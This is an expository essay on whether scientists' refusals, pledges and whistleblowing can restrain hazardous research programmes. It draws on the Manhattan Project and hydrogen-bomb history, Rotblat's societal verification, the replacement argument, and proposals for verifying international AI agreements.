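# Whistleblowing and pledges as checks on hazardous research programmes

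## Refusing, promising and reporting: the basic ideas

Scientists and engineers have at times tried to restrain dangerous research from the inside. Some have refused to work on it, some have promised in advance not to, and some have reported it to a person or body with the power to intervene. Governments can also restrain research through measures such as inspection, licensing and control of funding, but the question here is whether, and under what conditions, the people who do the research can restrain it themselves.

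A hazardous research programme is organised research, legal or not, whose conduct or results could cause large-scale harm. Most cases come from three fields. In weapons work, states employ scientists to develop nuclear, chemical or biological arms. In biology, the main worry is gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a presidential order, calls such work "dangerous" when it makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible and could have significant consequences for society. In artificial intelligence, the worry is frontier models, the largest systems. California law defines these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New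 Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

### Leaving, promising, telling

Refusing means declining a job, turning down a task or resigning, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. A refuser withdraws labour and need not tell anyone why. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means speaking up, whether or not one leaves. Reporting is a form of voice. Many people both refuse and report, and the order matters because someone who has left may no longer know what the programme is doing.

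A pledge is a stated promise by a person or organisation to do or not do a kind of work. An abstinence pledge is a promise to refrain from something altogether. The best-studied example is the virginity pledge that many American teenagers have taken. Some pledges are conditional and bind only once enough other people have signed.

A code of conduct is a profession's or institution's written rules on how its members should behave, whether or not there are penalties for breaking them. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, which describes an initiative by scientists in Switzerland, compared eight codes on the misuse of biology and found that they often go beyond what the law requires. Under typical rules, researchers should routinely assess their own projects, modify them to reduce risks, and report the risks they find. A code can therefore contain a promise to report as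 well as a promise to abstain.

A moratorium is an agreed halt to a line of research, for a set time or until some condition is met. It differs from a ban that a funder imposes. In 2025, a White House order told agencies to suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy was ready. Like a moratorium, this halt was to last until a condition was met, but the scientists had not agreed to it. By contrast, scientists themselves met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. Their conference led to federal guidelines that forbade certain experiments, and *Pathogen Security* credits this early action with sparing the field restrictive legislation.

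Most of these promises rest only on the word of whoever makes them. A commitment device is an arrangement by which people set themselves a penalty for going back on a plan, or make going back impossible. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) gives the example of Rachel, a runner about to start a ten-mile training session. She signs a contract with a friend under which she owes the friend $1,000 if she walks. When she signs, she thinks the run is worth the effort, but she expects to disagree a few miles on, when she is tired. Let B be the benefit she sees in running on at that point and C the cost she feels, both in dollars. Without the contract, B is less than C, so she walks. With it, she keeps running as long as B + 1,000 is greater than C. If C is greater than B + 1,000, she walks anyway and owes her friend the money.

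Bryan and colleagues call a commitment device "hard" when it carries a harsh penalty or a reward, and "soft" when the only consequence of failure is psychological. Their example of a soft one is a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". Most scientists' pledges are soft, because a person who breaks one may lose some self-respect and some standing among colleagues, but rarely any money. Pledges fit the economists' idea only loosely, because it leaves out arrangements that people enter in order to influence others, and a scientist who signs a public pledge is usually trying to influence her colleagues as well as to bind herself. A pledge that does little to bind its signatories might still work as a signal, so an assessment should look for both effects.

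Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure, to someone who may be able to act on it, of wrongdoing or danger. The usual definition is narrower. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), whose definition most later researchers have adopted, refers to illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under an employer's control. It does not count a member who only suggests improvements to something the organisation has every right to do. That distinction is awkward for research, because a virologist may think an experiment reckless while her institute, her funder and the law all regard it as legitimate, and her warning is the kind of act at issue here.

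Internal whistleblowing goes to someone inside the organisation, such as a manager, a safety committee or the board. External whistleblowing goes to a regulator, a legislator, the police or the press. Some channels fall between the two. *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations* describes the audit unit at Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, which is part of Gavi but outside the chain of command of those who report to it. The same person often makes both kinds of report. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of these people made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. The lists include only well-known cases in which the report had some success,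 so the figures describe prominent disclosures and cannot be generalised to ordinary employees with concerns.

### What has to go right

A report restrains a programme only if a whole chain of events holds.

Someone has to see the danger, and that person is nearly always an insider. At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study belonged to the organisation they reported. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) expect the same in AI, where often only the people who helped create a model will have the information and expertise to identify its risks.

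The insider then has to recognise what she sees as a danger. This step is easy to overlook because people who commit fraud usually know what they are doing. A scientist who has never thought about misuse has nothing to report, however brave she is. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research in countries from the United Kingdom to Kenya and Ukraine which found that practising life scientists had little awareness of how others might misuse their work.

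She must also speak up. Near and Miceli expect people to do so when the matter is serious, when they know where to report it, when they think a report will do some good and when they can bear the personal consequences. The hope of doing good seems to matter more than fear of retaliation, which means punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or the loss of shares. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees that they cite, about 80% of respondents put effectiveness among the two considerations that would matter most to them, and about 40% included protection from retaliation.

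Next, somebody has to believe her. Managers who reject a warning may be covering something up, but they may also have information she lacks, or weigh the risk differently in good faith.

Last, the report must reach a body able to stop the work. Researchers disagree about what counts as success. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* sets out two tests. Under the strict test, the practice has to end within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report. Under the looser one, it is enough for the organisation to open an investigation or take corrective steps. The strict test is better suited here, because an inquiry does not restrain hazardous research if the experiments continue unchanged.

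A process with five steps can fail often even if each step is fairly reliable. If each step worked seven times in ten, independently of the others, only about one danger in six would lead to a halt (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent. For example, people who doubt that anyone will act on a report are less likely to make one. However, a programme with hundreds of staff has hundreds of possible reporters, and one may be enough.

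A pledge works by reducing the number of people willing to work on a programme. People have to sign it and keep it even when that means giving something up, and the programme must find them hard to replace. Suppose that 100 specialists can do a certain kind of work and 40 of them pledge not to. When good offers arrive, 20 of the 40 hold firm. If the programme fills 15 of those 20 places with other people, it has lost five workers. Filling a refuser's place with someone else is called replacement, and it can undo even a sincere refusal. The loss could be smaller than five if some of the people who kept their word would never have taken the job anyway. It could be far larger if one of the five is the only person who knows how to do a step that the rest of the work depends on.

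Refusal without a prior promise faces the same two tests of cost and replacement. For a moratorium, the replacement may be a whole laboratory in another country that never agreed to stop. For a code of conduct, members must also know that it exists and see that it applies to their everyday work.

### Why a hazard is harder to report than a fraud

Much of what researchers know about whistleblowing comes from cases of fraud, corruption and breaches of safety rules, where there is usually a clear violation. The US Office of Research Integrity, which handles misconduct in federally funded health research, similarly defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and expressly excludes "differences of opinion". This definition covers a scientist who invents the results of a safe experiment, but not one who carries out a reckless experiment and reports it honestly.

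A warning about a hazard concerns harm that has not happened yet, such as a future pandemic, so it is harder to verify than an allegation of fraud, which an investigator can check by comparing the suspect paper with the laboratory notebooks. If the warning prevents the disaster, the whistleblower may never be able to show that she was right. Legislators also have trouble dealing with harm that has not happened yet. A bill that US senators introduced in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers covers "substantial and specific" dangers, and Bullock and Arnold conclude that fears of highly speculative harm would probably fall outside it.

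Hazardous research is also often legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can, with a little manipulation, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. They say it is highly uncertain whether any of this breaks the law, and that an employee who told a government agency in confidence might have no remedy if the company fired her. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies had made the general point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California has since partly closed this gap by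 forbidding developers of frontier models to retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks.

Whether dangerous biology research is legal can depend on who funds it. A US policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains. The policy is not a general ban on the experiments. The government wants Congress to pass new legislation to manage the risks of privately funded work.

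Experts disagree about the risk itself, and the wish to protect their grants explains only part of the disagreement. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of reactions to new US rules on high-risk pathogen research, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight and fears that the rules could prove too loose as well as too tight. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks they will discourage all research on infectious disease. Scientists are also divided over a ban on "mirror life", engineered microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. These microbes could in theory threaten all life on Earth. An official who receives a warning about such work cannot settle whether it is true just by asking experts, because they will give her different answers.

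Finally, secrecy may be lawful, unlike a fraudster's concealment of evidence. States classify weapons research under law, and companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats trade secrecy and copyright as potential obstacles to disclosure about AI. Even the signatories of the open letter accepted that people who raise concerns should not release confidential information unnecessarily. The problem is harder in biology, because the details that would prove a danger may also teach someone how to cause it. Under the codes in the Swiss comparison, scientists are asked both to report risks and to protect sensitive data, and a whistleblower could find it hard to do both.

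### Three views and the questions between them

The most hopeful view is that scientists can stop or slow a hazardous programme by refusing to work on it, pledging not to, or reporting it, because the programme needs their labour and often their silence. Sceptics hold that such acts change little, because people break their promises, others replace those who refuse, and warnings are not given or are ignored. A third view is that refusing, promising and reporting work only when people have something to lose by breaking their word, when many act together, or when the law supports them.

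These views differ on four questions of fact. Do people keep promises to abstain once doing so requires sacrifice? Does refusal slow a programme, rather than leading it to hire someone else? Do those who see a danger report it? When they do, does the work stop? A yes to the first two questions, or to the last two, would support the hopeful view, and a no to all four would support the sceptics. If the third view is right, the answers should vary from case to case, depending on whether penalties, large numbers of other people or a law supported the person who acted.

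## The case that scientists' consciences can stop dangerous work

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on theirs, and he left. The project continued and produced a working bomb the following summer. Rotblat nevertheless spent much of the rest of his life arguing that scientists' consciences could stop this kind of work, and his is one of the fullest statements of that view. He wanted scientists to promise not to take part, and he wanted everyone, including scientists, to report those who did.

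### The oath

Rotblat helped found Pugwash, an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In 1999 he proposed a Hippocratic oath for scientists in *Science* and endorsed a pledge from the movement's American student group. The biologist Lewis Wolpert, who opposed the idea, reprinted the pledge. Signatories promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment", and to consider the ethics of their work before they act. They sign because "individual responsibility is the first step on the path to peace".

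Similar oaths were already in circulation, and Science for Peace's *An Oath for Scientists?* collects several from 1987 and 1988. One, by David Krieger of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, is an abstinence pledge in which signatories promise never to knowingly contribute their talents to weapons or the military systems that support them. The Buenos Aires Oath leaves more to the individual, who promises to do only research that she believes is in the best interests of society and peace, whatever her employer or government tells her. Guillermo LeMarchand, who did much to bring it about, calculated that 30% of the world's scientists, engineers and technicians worked on military research and development. If he was right, an oath that spread widely enough could have deprived weapons programmes of labour they would struggle to replace.

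Wolpert objected that nobody can foresee how others will use a discovery. The biologists who moved nuclei between frog cells in the 1960s wanted to know whether genes switch off for good as an embryo develops, and produced clones only incidentally. He also thought the pledge would bar scientists from all defence work. He asked whether anyone would have praised Western physicists for refusing to build the bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war. He believed scientists should publish what they know and leave the decisions to elected representatives.

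The German example does little to undermine Rotblat, who worked on the bomb for as long as he thought Germany might get one. The wording of the pledge is a bigger problem. It forbids only work *intended* to harm, so people could keep it faithfully and still do most of the research that worries its supporters. A virologist who makes a pathogen more transmissible to prepare a vaccine does not intend harm, and a weapons designer can say that she intends to deter a war.

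### From Szilard to societal verification

Reporting looks more promising than an oath, because it may take only one person. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a workshop report from Princeton University, traces the idea to a 1946 essay by Leo Szilard, another Manhattan Project physicist, on whether inspection could prevent an arms race. In the late 1950s Lewis Bohn, who had written on the subject for the RAND Corporation, and Seymour Melman each developed a version in which ordinary people would report their own government's breaches of arms agreements to an international authority. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn then made such reporting a duty in their proposed revision of the United Nations Charter.

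The idea briefly had official support. *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971) recounts that at a question-and-answer session in 1960, a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let his whole population act as an inspection force. Khrushchev replied that he would sign such a proposal at any time. Nothing came of it. American officials worried about spying, and governments developed surveillance planes and satellites that let them watch each other without help from citizens.

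Rotblat revived the scheme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and inspectors had discovered that Iraq had hidden nuclear work from them for years. Under societal verification, as he called it, the whole community uses means other than technical inspection to check that states comply with a treaty. Rotblat (1993) argued in *Societal Verification* that technical methods that work 90–95% of the time are good enough for most weapons, but not for a treaty that abolishes nuclear arms, because a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail all the others. He wanted citizens to help detect violations that those methods missed.

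His scheme begins with a treaty clause that requires every state that signs to pass a law making it both a right and a civic duty to report violations. Bohn had gone further and wanted it to be a crime to keep a violation secret. He also wanted governments to publicise the law, with failure to do so treated as a major breach of the treaty.

Whistleblowers need somewhere to report. Rotblat proposed a United Nations agency with monitoring offices in each country, and television and newspaper advertisements explaining how to reach it. To protect informants, he drew on a text by Clark and Sohn that forbids any nation to penalise informants and offers asylum to them and their families.

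Scientists' organisations would also keep registers of specialists and look for signs of a secret project, such as a physicist who moves to a new post and stops publishing, an institute that recruits far more young engineers than its stated purpose requires, or large purchases of certain equipment. This part of the scheme relies on outsiders, so it does not depend on anyone inside the project having a conscience.

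Finally, the agency has to deal with mistakes and hoaxes, including floods of false reports from a government that wants to discredit the system before cheating. Rotblat suggested ignoring anonymous reports, checking each informant's good faith, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. Ignoring anonymous reports would silence the insiders with the most to fear, a problem he does not discuss.

Supporters of whistleblowing disagreed about whether to reward informants. In 1961 Szilard proposed that the accused government should pay an informant a tax-free one million dollars, and get it back if the information proved invalid. Bohn, Clark and Sohn also favoured rewards. Rotblat was willing to cover expenses and accepted that a reward might sometimes help, but he thought people should report out of moral obligation, and he feared that money would encourage false reports. Portnoy found it hard to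 imagine how anyone would deliver the reward if the informant's own government were hostile.

### How many would need to speak

Rotblat's evidence that people would report their own governments was a 1958 poll by the American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates in the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and India. In all six countries, a decisive majority thought citizens should have a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half said they would report such an attempt themselves. Overall, 84% of scientists and engineers were willing to report, compared with 69% of other people. Rotblat concluded that scientists were the key group.

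These figures should be heavily discounted. Rotblat calls the difference significant, but scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the samples. Portnoy noticed that the pollsters asked whether respondents would report "someone" in their country who was secretly making forbidden weapons, and many people may have pictured a criminal gang rather than their own prime minister. All six countries were democracies. People also often fail to do what they tell pollsters they would do.

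The hopeful view can survive a very large discount, however, because of some simple arithmetic. Suppose that n insiders know about a violation and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability p of reporting it. Each stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 200 insiders independently has a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. For an even chance of exposure, each insider needs only about a 1-in-290 chance of speaking out. If inspectors would independently catch 95% of violations, adding these 200 people, each with a 1% chance of speaking out, would cut a violator's chance of escaping detection from 5% to about 0.7%, which is the kind of improvement Rotblat hoped for.

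The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The following illustrations change one or two of them at a time.

| Situation | Insiders who could report | Chance that each reports | Chance of enough reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 1% | 87% |
| The programme screens its staff for loyalty | 200 | 0.1% | 18% |
| Only 20 of the staff understand what they are working on | 20 | 1% | 18% |
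| A group of ten does all the work | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| The agency acts only after three reports | 200 | 1% | 32% |
| An even chance that fear silences everyone; otherwise 2% each | 200 | 1% on average | 49% |

Secret programmes do screen and divide their staff. Portnoy quotes an analyst of Soviet research who expected a few idealists to be weak links in any big secret project, unless the state had frightened them enough or picked them for fanatical patriotism. People may also not know what they are helping to build. The German V-2 rocket of the Second World War had more than 80,000 parts, so thousands of people worked on it, but someone who machines a valve may not know what it is for.

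The row for three reports matters because Rotblat wrote that the authorities would need "only a few reports" to open an investigation, and a few reports are much harder to get than one.

Shared fear weakens the argument most. In the last row, the average insider is as likely to report as in the starting case, but the chance of exposure falls from 87% to 49% because insiders tend to speak or stay silent together. This pattern is realistic, since colleagues hear about the same arrests and often hold the same beliefs about the enemy. If all 200 always made the same choice, the chance of a report would be 1%, and hiring another thousand people would not raise it. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands, is an obvious test of the argument.

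The number of insiders also depends on what the treaty forbids. Portnoy considered a freeze that left the United States and the Soviet Union with more than 1,000 land-based missiles each. To gain a real advantage, a cheat would have to build so many more that thousands of citizens would know. But under a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, a handful of scientists and politicians might put together three or four warheads small enough to fit in suitcases. Rotblat, who wanted abolition, maintained that even keeping a hidden arsenal takes many specialists and complex facilities. His argument is more convincing for a state that has to make new bombs than for one that has hidden a few it already had.

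A system with thousands of possible informants will also receive many mistaken reports, but Portnoy thought an agency could cope. From 1953 to 1970, the European Commission on Human Rights received more than 4,600 applications from individuals and groups. It dismissed about 95% without asking the accused government for comment, and referred only about 18 cases to a higher body. For arms control, he proposed passing each report to a rival power, which would compare it with its own intelligence and confront the accused state only if the grounds seemed serious.

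### Contradictory orders

Portnoy liked the idea of popular inspection but doubted that a legal duty to report would achieve much. He expected people to do nothing if the treaty required them to report a violation but their government wanted secrecy, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. Repealing the secrecy laws would not be enough, because informal repression and social ostracism would remain. He had more faith in persuading people that the treaty served their country's interests and their own.

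Rotblat, who knew Portnoy's article, answered that the law could remove the contradiction. Once the treaty and the national code both require people to report, telling an international agency about a secret weapon is no longer treason and loses much of its stigma. He also appealed to "loyalty to mankind". People already extend their loyalty from family to profession to nation, he argued, and the threat of nuclear war gives them a reason to extend it to mankind. He thought scientists had gone furthest in developing this wider loyalty because their work has always crossed borders.

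This settles the conflict between statutes. It does less to protect the person Portnoy was worried about, whose government has signed the treaty but secretly decided to break it. Such a government will find ways to punish her whatever the law says.

Rotblat accepted that most people expected citizen reporting to fail in dictatorships, and he used Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his test. If most of the world had signed, Iraq could refuse to join, but other states would take this as a declaration that it wanted nuclear weapons and respond with sanctions and strict import controls. Or it could join and accept monitoring offices in the country, where Iraqis could report. Even in such countries, he wrote, "there are bound to be many scientists with a social conscience". But the secret police can watch an office, and Portnoy would have relied on the post instead, with the agency sending test letters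 to check that they arrived. That would reveal whether the government was opening the mail, but not whether citizens were too frightened to write.

### The Rotblat clause and treaties on AI

During the negotiations for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, states considered but did not agree to a "Rotblat clause", which would have set out ways for citizens to report violations and protections for those who did. By then some experts were using Rotblat's term "societal verification" for something milder. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) applies it to the analysis of public information, such as commercial satellite images and social media, and expressly rules out asking citizens to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies".

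Proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence have revived the idea of whistleblowing as a check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends asylum for whistleblowers and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and estimates that states could set these up in less than a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also provides for whistleblowers. Its reasoning, which is close to Rotblat's, is that people working on a secret project may speak up because they fear what they are building.

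Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They treat whistleblower programmes as one of six largely independent ways to check compliance, which also include security features in chips. The formula can be roughly applied to their counts of the people whom companies publicly credited with work on three large models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94% for GPT-4 and above 99% for the other two. But OpenAI listed only 85 people as core contributors to GPT-4. If only they knew of the violation, the chance would drop to 57%, and a determined violator would choose an even smaller group and vet its members.

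Baker and colleagues' plan is designed to stop an employer from identifying whistleblowers by watching who visits the inspectors. The developer would have to send all its relevant employees, at regular intervals and for the same length of time, to a building that the inspecting side has secured. Inside, each employee would privately read the parts of her employer's official declarations that concern her own work and say whether they match what she knows. She could therefore expose a violation without having recognised it as one beforehand. The plan also allows for financial rewards, which would be paid only after independent confirmation of the allegation, to limit false claims. Even so, Baker and colleagues think it is unclear whether these measures would work against a state that kept its staff loyal and told each of them very little.

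Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would give people a smaller role, relying mainly on hardware in data centres and using checks on personnel in parallel. Any inspection can expose secrets unrelated to the treaty, and they consider this risk much more severe with personnel than with machines. Baker and colleagues would reduce this risk by agreeing the questions in advance and letting each employee disclose only a very small amount of information.

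Inspectors may have to rely on people when the forbidden activity is research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Secret AI projects therefore look harder to detect than secret weapons programmes were. The paper proposes anonymous channels, which Rotblat had rejected. It also suggests that world leaders publicly declare participation in restricted research a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. Such a declaration would address Portnoy's worry about contradictory orders, provided that employees believed it.

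Automation could also weaken this check, since a company that needs fewer engineers has fewer people who might report it. Baker and colleagues expect some humans to remain, as managers or as staff who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. People could remove that training, but whoever did so would know about the violation and could report it.

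## The case that refusal and promises change little

A programme can often replace a scientist who refuses to work on it for reasons of conscience. In 1949 the physicist Edward Teller was recruiting for the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the bombs of 1945, and he went first to Enrico Fermi. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Fermi hoped the bomb would not work and told him "I will not work on it". Teller then went to Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the wartime bomb. Bethe had strong misgivings, but he began work on the hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1950. Despite his earlier refusal, Fermi was also doing calculations on the design that summer.

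Most scepticism about refusal starts from the thought Hans Bethe used to explain his work on the bomb in a 1968 interview: "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would." Briggle quotes the remark in the encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans*.

### Replacement

The replacement argument holds that refusing a job makes less difference than it seems to, because someone else will probably take it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the job if she had not, so her real contribution is smaller than 100 lives. Similarly, a chemist who turns down a job in a weapons laboratory prevents only the harm that her replacement does not do. Politicians apply the argument to countries. In 2002 Tony Blair,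 then British prime minister, defended arms exports by saying that otherwise "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels, *If I don’t do it somebody else will*).

How much a programme loses depends on how many places it can fill and how good the newcomers are. Suppose that R researchers refuse, that the programme replaces a fraction f of them, and that each replacement does a fraction q of the refuser's work. The programme then loses the work of

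R × (1 − f × q)

researchers. If 100 of 1,000 researchers refuse, the programme fills 90 of their places, and each newcomer is 95% as productive, the loss is 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 14.5 researchers, or 1.45% of the workforce. A project that would have taken the full staff five years takes about four weeks longer.

Other assumptions, equally invented, give very different results:

| Situation in a programme of 1,000 | Refusers | Share replaced | Output of each replacement | Loss of work | Delay to a five-year project |
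|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skills | 100 | 90% | 95% | 1.45% | 4 weeks |
| Slow training: no replacements for two years, then as above | 100 | 0%, then 90% | 95% | 10%, then 1.45% | 3 months |
| Rare skills | 100 | 30% | 70% | 7.9% | 5 months |
| Half the field refuses every employer | 500 | 20% | 80% | 42% | 3 years 7 months |

Refusal across all employers damages a programme most because it takes away replacements as well as current staff, but it is also the hardest kind to organise.

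Los Alamos after the war resembled the second row. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 and classified until about 1980, Bethe (1982) recalls that the laboratory's Theoretical Division shrank from over thirty scientists to eight in 1946. Few left in protest; they wanted to return to teaching and open research, but the laboratory lost as much labour as it would have in a protest. At the start of 1950 the division had only 22 members. It passed fifty by 1954, and Bethe credits the universities, which had trained far more physicists after the war than before it.

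Replacement therefore took years, but Bethe denied that the shortage had delayed the hydrogen bomb, because the project also lacked a workable idea, good enough fission bombs to ignite it and fast enough computers. In 1954 a government board was deciding whether to strip Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, of his security clearance. Bethe told the board, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that more people could not have brought more progress between January 1950 and early 1951. Even a large refusal does little to slow a programme at such a time. Bethe had a motive for playing down any delay, because he was defending a friend and a laboratory against the charge that they had dragged their feet, but his technical reasons are specific and plausible.

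Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with the idea for the hydrogen bomb's design in early 1951. Bethe called Teller's part a stroke of genius of a kind nobody can plan for. If Teller had refused to work on the bomb in 1950, it might have arrived much later. He left Los Alamos in September 1951 after quarrels over the schedule and staffing, and the laboratory still tested the design on time in November 1952. He had been close to irreplaceable, but within a few months the project could go on without him. The argument that refusal changes little depends on researchers being interchangeable. That may be roughly right for most of them, but a researcher can't use the argument to work out whether she is an exception.

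80,000 Hours once used the argument that workers are replaceable as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In 2015 it apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version. It pointed out that some skilled posts stay empty when the best candidate declines, and that half of a large harm is still a large harm. These points mean that anyone who takes a dangerous job on the grounds that she is replaceable needs evidence about that job, though they do not prove that refusal achieves much.

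A refusal can also influence people even if it doesn't reduce the labour available. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "it would make no difference if I do it", and Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of teaching notes, applies it to a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) summarises one of Glover's replies, which is that effects can spiral. If supporters of a party that always loses stop voting because it seems pointless, more of them may give up next time. A lone refusal could likewise keep others from concluding that everyone has accepted the work.

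Refusals may also influence employers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures. If he is right, someone who explains her refusal can change an employer even if it can easily replace her. This should work best where employers compete hard for a few people, and hardly at all at a state laboratory that drafts its staff.

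### Who takes the empty place

If people who refuse are replaced, a programme might stay as large as before but become more dangerous. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagined George, an unemployed chemist with small children who opposes chemical warfare and is offered a job at a laboratory that researches it. An older colleague tells him that if he declines, the post will go to a man without his scruples, who would probably push the research "with greater zeal". Williams meant the case as a problem for utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences alone. It also illustrates the selection argument, that if careful people leave, those who remain will be less careful.

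Who refuses can matter even when nearly all refusers are replaced. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 researchers in the earlier example are careful enough to object to a reckless step, that all 100 refusers come from this group, and that one in ten of the 90 newcomers is equally careful. The programme now has 109 careful researchers instead of 200. It has lost 1.45% of its output and almost half of its likely objectors. If each careful researcher has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, and nobody else would report one, the chance of at least one report falls from 87% to 67%.

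When Bethe visited Los Alamos around April 1950 to defend the scientific advisers who had opposed a crash programme, he met "almost universal hostility". The selection argument predicts such hostility, but this is weak evidence for it because opinions had also changed. Bethe says many of the scientists who had left became willing to return to weapons work because of Soviet conduct after the war, above all the rejection of international control of atomic energy.

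If refusal leaves the work to less careful people, careful people should stay. Bethe argued that "by working on these weapons one earns the right to be heard" about their use, and his career gives the argument some support. He sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, advised the American delegation at the 1958 Geneva test-ban talks, and campaigned for the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests. Amodei makes a similar case for building AI. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that a careful company can spread better practices to the rest of the industry.

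The hydrogen bomb also shows that being heard may change little. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer, advised against an all-out effort. Few scientists had more standing, but President Truman ordered a full-scale programme three months later. Inside Los Alamos, Ulam checked the calculations behind Teller's original design on his own initiative and found them wrong, but the laboratory kept working at full energy on a test connected with that design. Ulam then helped to find the design that worked. Bethe had joined in the hope of proving that no hydrogen bomb was possible. When doubters stay, a programme may make more use of their talent than of their doubts.

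### Telling people less

Managers who fear leaks can tell each person only what her task requires. One leak could therefore leave fewer people able to recognise and report the next danger.

A government can also silence people who already understand the danger. Bethe testified that after Truman's decision Oppenheimer would never discuss policy with him, because the president had directed the advisory committee not to discuss its reasons. Bethe did not say what prompted the order, so his testimony does not show that dissent causes secrecy.

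However, a programme that isolates its staff to prevent leaks may slow its own research. Ulam could find the mistake in the hydrogen bomb calculations because he had access to another group's work. Such errors would last longer in a laboratory that kept its groups strictly apart.

### Losing to a rival

A company that stops work on its own is in the same position as one person who refuses. Suppose it does 30% of the research in its field, and its rivals take over 90% of that work at 95% of the productivity. The rivals then replace 85.5% of its output, so the field slows by 14.5% of 30%, or a little over 4%. The company also gives up its influence, and its rivals may be less careful than it was.

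Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that declining to build advanced AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He still wants companies to slow down, and proposed three steps. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first, which gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two, limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries and an understanding with authoritarian ones, need other parties to agree. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* expresses doubt that companies will hold back for long under commercial pressure, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

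Governments were no keener on a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

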